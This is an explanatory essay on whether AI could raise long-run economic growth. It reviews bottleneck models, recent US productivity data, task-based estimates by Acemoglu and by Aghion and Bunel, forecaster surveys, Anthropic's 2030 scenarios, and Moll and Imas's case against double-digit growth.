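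Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's view that growth may not need a large part of the work people now do. Machines might never take over this supplementary work, because computing power would go to more important tasks, such as reducing existential risks. In Baumol's cost disease, by contrast, the work that stays human slows the rest of the economy. *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), summarises the result as growth that no longer depends on human labour.

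The result holds only if machines can do all the bottleneck work, including physical work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that some physical tasks always need people:

growth of output = (1 − θ) × growth of computing power + θ × (growth of workforce + growth of output per worker)

where θ is the weight of physical work. If θ is one half, computing power grows by 20 percent a year, the workforce is constant and physical workers improve by 1 percent a year, output still grows by 10.5 percent. But this formula sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at 1. With any lower value, growth would fall toward 1 percent as physical work became scarcer relative to thinking.

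If physical work can be automated but needs more computing than cognitive work, the delay depends on how much more. In Bara's example, a physical task needs 10 million times as much computing as a cognitive one. If computing power grew by about 20 percent a year, machines would take over physical work about 80 years after cognitive work. If it grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity has recently, more than tripling each year, the gap would be under 15 years. His ratio is a rough guess, and computing capacity can't triple every year for long.

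People may keep some jobs, such as live music and care, because customers want a person to do them. If people always spent 20 percent of their income on these services and the supply never grew, 10 percent annual growth in everything else would still raise GDP by 8 percent a year. But if the services took a rising share of spending, as in Baumol's account, they would be bottleneck work by Restrepo's definition, and his result would no longer apply.

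Laws can create bottlenecks too. A rule that a doctor must sign every prescription has the same economic effect as a task that machines can't do. Political opposition can also limit computing power. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an *Economist* report that Cunningham's team cites. In Restrepo's model, growth would then be limited by how fast governments, neighbours and power companies let computing capacity expand.

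## What do the data so far and the forecasts say about AI and growth?

American output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before. In nonfarm businesses, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the rise over the full year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, so output per hour is almost 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

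The size of the pickup in productivity growth depends on the starting date and on later revisions. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then to late 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its figure for average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mostly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first estimated.

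Growth in output per hour is now well below its pace during the computer boom, when it averaged 3.3 percent a year from 1997 to 2005 before slowing again. A few years of faster growth, whatever their cause, can't show whether long-run growth has a ceiling.

### Did AI cause the pickup?

AI probably accounts for little of the recent pickup in American productivity growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the pickup mostly reflects factors that were already at work before generative AI spread. Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all in 2026, so it can hardly have raised national productivity much in 2023.

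Productivity growth over the past year was also no faster than the average since 2019, although AI use has grown rapidly. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as economists would expect if machines were taking over work. But the share was already falling in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT was released.

Others see early signs of an effect. *AI may be starting to show up in the productivity data*, a February 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, points to strong productivity growth in Britain and the United States. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, estimates its effect indirectly from industry data. In the paper's main model, AI raises productivity and saves on inputs. This result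 is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread, so the evidence is thin.

The Federal Reserve economists think AI will probably have large, persistent effects on productivity, with most of the change still to come.

### Large gains on tasks, small gains in totals

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30 percent in two specific uses. Both findings can be true if those uses are a small part of the economy. Suppose they account for 3 percent of all costs, and workers rely on AI for half of that work. Producing 30 percent more with the same labour cuts the cost of a task by 23 percent, so the saving across the economy is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.23, or 0.35 percent. Spread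 over three years, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is smaller than the correction the Bureau made in March.

Firms may gain even less than this. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) points out that adoption is uneven and that firms must make other investments to benefit from AI. Quality can also fall when people use AI for tasks it can't yet do well. An office that writes reports 30 percent faster produces no more if the manager who approves them is already working at full capacity.

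### Building data centres raises GDP before AI does

Companies' spending on AI also affects GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how the US national accounts record the AI boom, with an emphasis on data centres, which attracted huge investment in 2025.

Imports don't count towards GDP, so if a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on imported equipment, GDP rises by $4 billion that year. If the company spends the same amount the next year, GDP stays at the higher level, so investment adds to growth only while it keeps increasing.

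The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expect about twice that in 2026. The increase is a little over 1 percent of American GDP. If half of the increase goes to imports, the rest adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth for one year, even if nobody uses the new computers. Growth of this kind can't last, because investment can't take a rising share of the economy forever.

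Official statistics can also miss some of AI's contribution. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as running expenses. A model that cost a billion dollars to train may therefore never count as investment in GDP, even if firms use it for years. The IMF concludes that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating its wider effect on productivity.

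Investment also reveals what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reason that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow along with their spending. In their model, rare booms raise the AI sector's productivity. They choose a boom large enough to justify the investment, which means multiplying that productivity by about 2.7. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment, productivity growth*, Jessica Wachter says that the investment companies have already committed to implies about five extra percentage points of GDP growth in total by 2030, an annual gain similar to that of the 1990s computer boom.

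*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* says in its abstract that the total could reach 58 points if more booms follow, and that expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. These figures depend on investors being right. Telecommunications companies also invested heavily in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt.

### One formula, two answers

Most careful estimates of AI's effect over a decade use a simple formula:

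gain in TFP = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving on each

Two estimates from 2024 show how much forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend on their inputs. For one of them, Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of American work tasks and that firms could profitably automate only about a quarter of those soon, according to *Productivity growth*, an anonymous explainer from Price of Thinking. He estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or 0.7 percent over ten years. Since only about 5 percent of tasks would be automated, the average cost saving on them must be about 14 percent. Saving a little over a quarter of the labour cost would achieve this if labour makes up about half of a task's cost.

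Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth, according to the review of earlier estimates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). They used a broader measure of the tasks AI can affect, which includes what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do with extra software around it. Their range reflects different assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks are worth automating.

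Modest changes to all three inputs can close the large gap between 0.07 points and a full point, because the inputs are multiplied together.

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20 percent | 25 percent | 14 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.07 points |
| Each twice as large | 40 percent | 50 percent | 28 percent | 5.6 percent | 0.56 points |
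| Each 2.65 times as large | 53 percent | 66 percent | 37 percent | 13 percent | 1.3 points |

*The last two rows show inputs that would give results near the two ends of Aghion and Bunel's range. They are not the inputs the two economists used.*

Acemoglu's inputs now look low. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a task that was ten times too expensive to automate in 2024 becomes worth automating in just over two years, if AI can do it well. One forecast in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) puts cognitive work at about 60 percent of the American wage bill, three times the share of tasks that Acemoglu assumed AI could affect. If AI could eventually help with all of that work, half of it were worth automating, and each automated task became 23 percent cheaper, the gain would be 6.9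 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year.

Such a gain would be visible, because adding it to the present 2.2 percent would raise growth in output per hour to 2.9 percent a year, as fast as during the post-war boom. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be impossible to detect, since the March correction alone was about three times as large. Still, he doesn't dismiss AI's longer-run importance. In July he and more than 200 other economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter about a possible transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

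Neither estimate is direct evidence about a long-run ceiling, because the formula gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares such a gain to the one from the light bulb, which raised growth only while people were adopting it. Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost to growth to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

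### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public (Klement, *How fast is AI going to develop?*). The respondents forecast growth first in general, then for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030.

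In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it.

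The median forecast in each of the five groups was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 1.7 to 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, but even in the rapid scenario their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent a year. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by then, which by itself would take about half a percentage point off annual growth. Output per worker would therefore grow faster than one would infer from the GDP forecast alone.

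Economists expect only 3.5 percent growth after machines have surpassed people at most tasks, far less than models of full automation predict. Respondents who kept their forecasts near the historical trend cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. But nobody has a track record of forecasting an economy like this, and the economists' answers varied much more in the rapid scenario. They disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve.

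### Anthropic's scenarios and the claims of AI executives

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy up to 2030 in three scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a commercial interest in the idea that AI will matter a great deal. The economists write that the views are their own, and one of them is Charles Jones, whose work on weak links is one of the main reasons to expect AI's effects to be slow.

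| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Average extra growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | 0.4 points a year |
| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 2 points a year |
| Extreme | 32 percent higher | 7 points a year |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth averages about 9 percent a year over the four years and reaches 15 percent only at the end. Workers receive 45 percent of income instead of today's 60, and almost a fifth of the people in cognitive occupations are out of work. The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so the small effects measured so far fit the extreme scenario as well as the modest one. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other shocks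 could hide the early signs.

When the economists put the median answers from a survey of 10,980 American adults into the model, the result is close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures people's expectations, which are poor evidence about what will happen.

The model is little help in judging whether growth has a long-run ceiling. It stops in 2030, leaves out robots, and allows AI to speed up research only slightly, because physical tasks hold research back. Because the model is semi-endogenous, a burst of 15 percent growth could still be followed by a return to 2 percent.

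Executives and employees of AI companies mostly give growth figures without an economic model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, but also that there is no scientific way to calculate such figures, according to *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* in the Czech business newspaper e15. In The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*, Elon Musk, whose companies also sell AI, guesses that AI will roughly double American growth in 2027. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect the economy to double within a single year at times in the 2030s. All three benefit if investors believe them, and only Musk's forecast is precise enough to check soon.

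Some models without that commercial interest also produce high growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Cunningham also lists a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18 percent while wages fall by about 85 percent.

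| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Growth a year | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median of every group | March 2026 | Medium to long run | 2.5 percent | None |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | March 2026 | 2050 | 3.5 percent | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | September 2026 | To 2030 | About 4 percent | Moderately wide use of AI |
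| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | September 2026 | 2030 | 15 percent | AI does almost half of cognitive work |
| Wachter and Wachter | June 2026 | Long run | About 7 percent | Profits justify AI investment |
| Musk | September 2026 | 2027 | 4 percent | None |
| Amodei | February 2026 | None given | 10 to 15 percent | None given |
| Epoch AI | – | When the condition holds | Over 20 percent | AI automates 30 percent of tasks |
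| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | Within 20 years | 18 percent | Full automation |

*Figures are for total GDP. Income per person would grow slightly more slowly while the population is still growing.*

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but doubt that GDP will do the same. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline.

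They recommend thinking first about how much income people will have, and then about growth rates. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent. If growth rose steadily from today's 2 percent, it would have to pass 7 percent by the end of the 15 years to double income. Their baseline is far from pessimistic. At 4.5 percent annual growth, income is 94 percent higher after 15 years, compared with 35 percent higher at 2 percent.

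Moll and Imas also state that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. A Solow model with plausible-looking numbers can produce a short explosion, because automation removes diminishing returns to capital. They argue that this requires five assumptions to hold at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. The light use of AI in most firms is evidence against this so far.
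- People keep spending a large share of their income on what machines make. If they spend more on personal care, scarce land or other things that machines can't fully produce, Baumol's cost disease holds growth back.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it. Displaced workers may spend less, and Korinek and colleagues leave out this effect on demand.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. To pull growth down from 15 to 10 percent for a year, attacks would have to cost about 5 percent of GDP, and the losses would have to keep rising to hold growth there.
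- Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research.

A short burst of growth doesn't require all five assumptions to hold. Korinek and colleagues reach 15 percent growth in 2030 with almost no help from faster research and no automation of physical work. Sustaining double-digit growth for a decade would be much harder without robots, because physical work would soon become the bottleneck. The second assumption seems the most important to me, since it depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which also drives Epoch AI's high figure.

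People who expect much faster growth usually start from the idea that machines could build more machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if labour were free, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He says in an interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), that the economy could roughly double every year, even under heavy regulation. He also thinks that countries that chose slower growth would lose out to competitors, and that scarce raw materials are not an absolute limit.

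Binder's estimate assumes free labour from the start, while Moll and Imas mainly doubt that the economy will reach that point within 15 years, so both could be right. A person who shared the interview online thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

A similar condition applies in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND. In its simulations, growth is at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045 in economies where AI agents make up 90 percent or more of the research workforce than in economies where AI remains a tool. Partial automation of research gives much smaller gains.

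Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies extrapolate from their own workplaces, where AI has changed a lot. Economists could make the opposite mistake after studying 150 years of steady 2 percent growth.

Moll has also bet money on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho pay $240,000 if American GDP per capita in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Otherwise they collect $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Measuring from the previous peak stops a rebound after a recession from counting, and AI systems don't count as part of the population.

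The odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth, so anyone who believes the chance is lower should take Moll's side. They don't show what either side believes, because the fast-growth side might accept poor odds to draw attention to the issue, and money would be worth less to them in a much richer world. A win for Moll also wouldn't rule out fast growth, since Moll would win even if income per person grew 10 percent a year from 2029 to 2033, a total rise of 61 percent.
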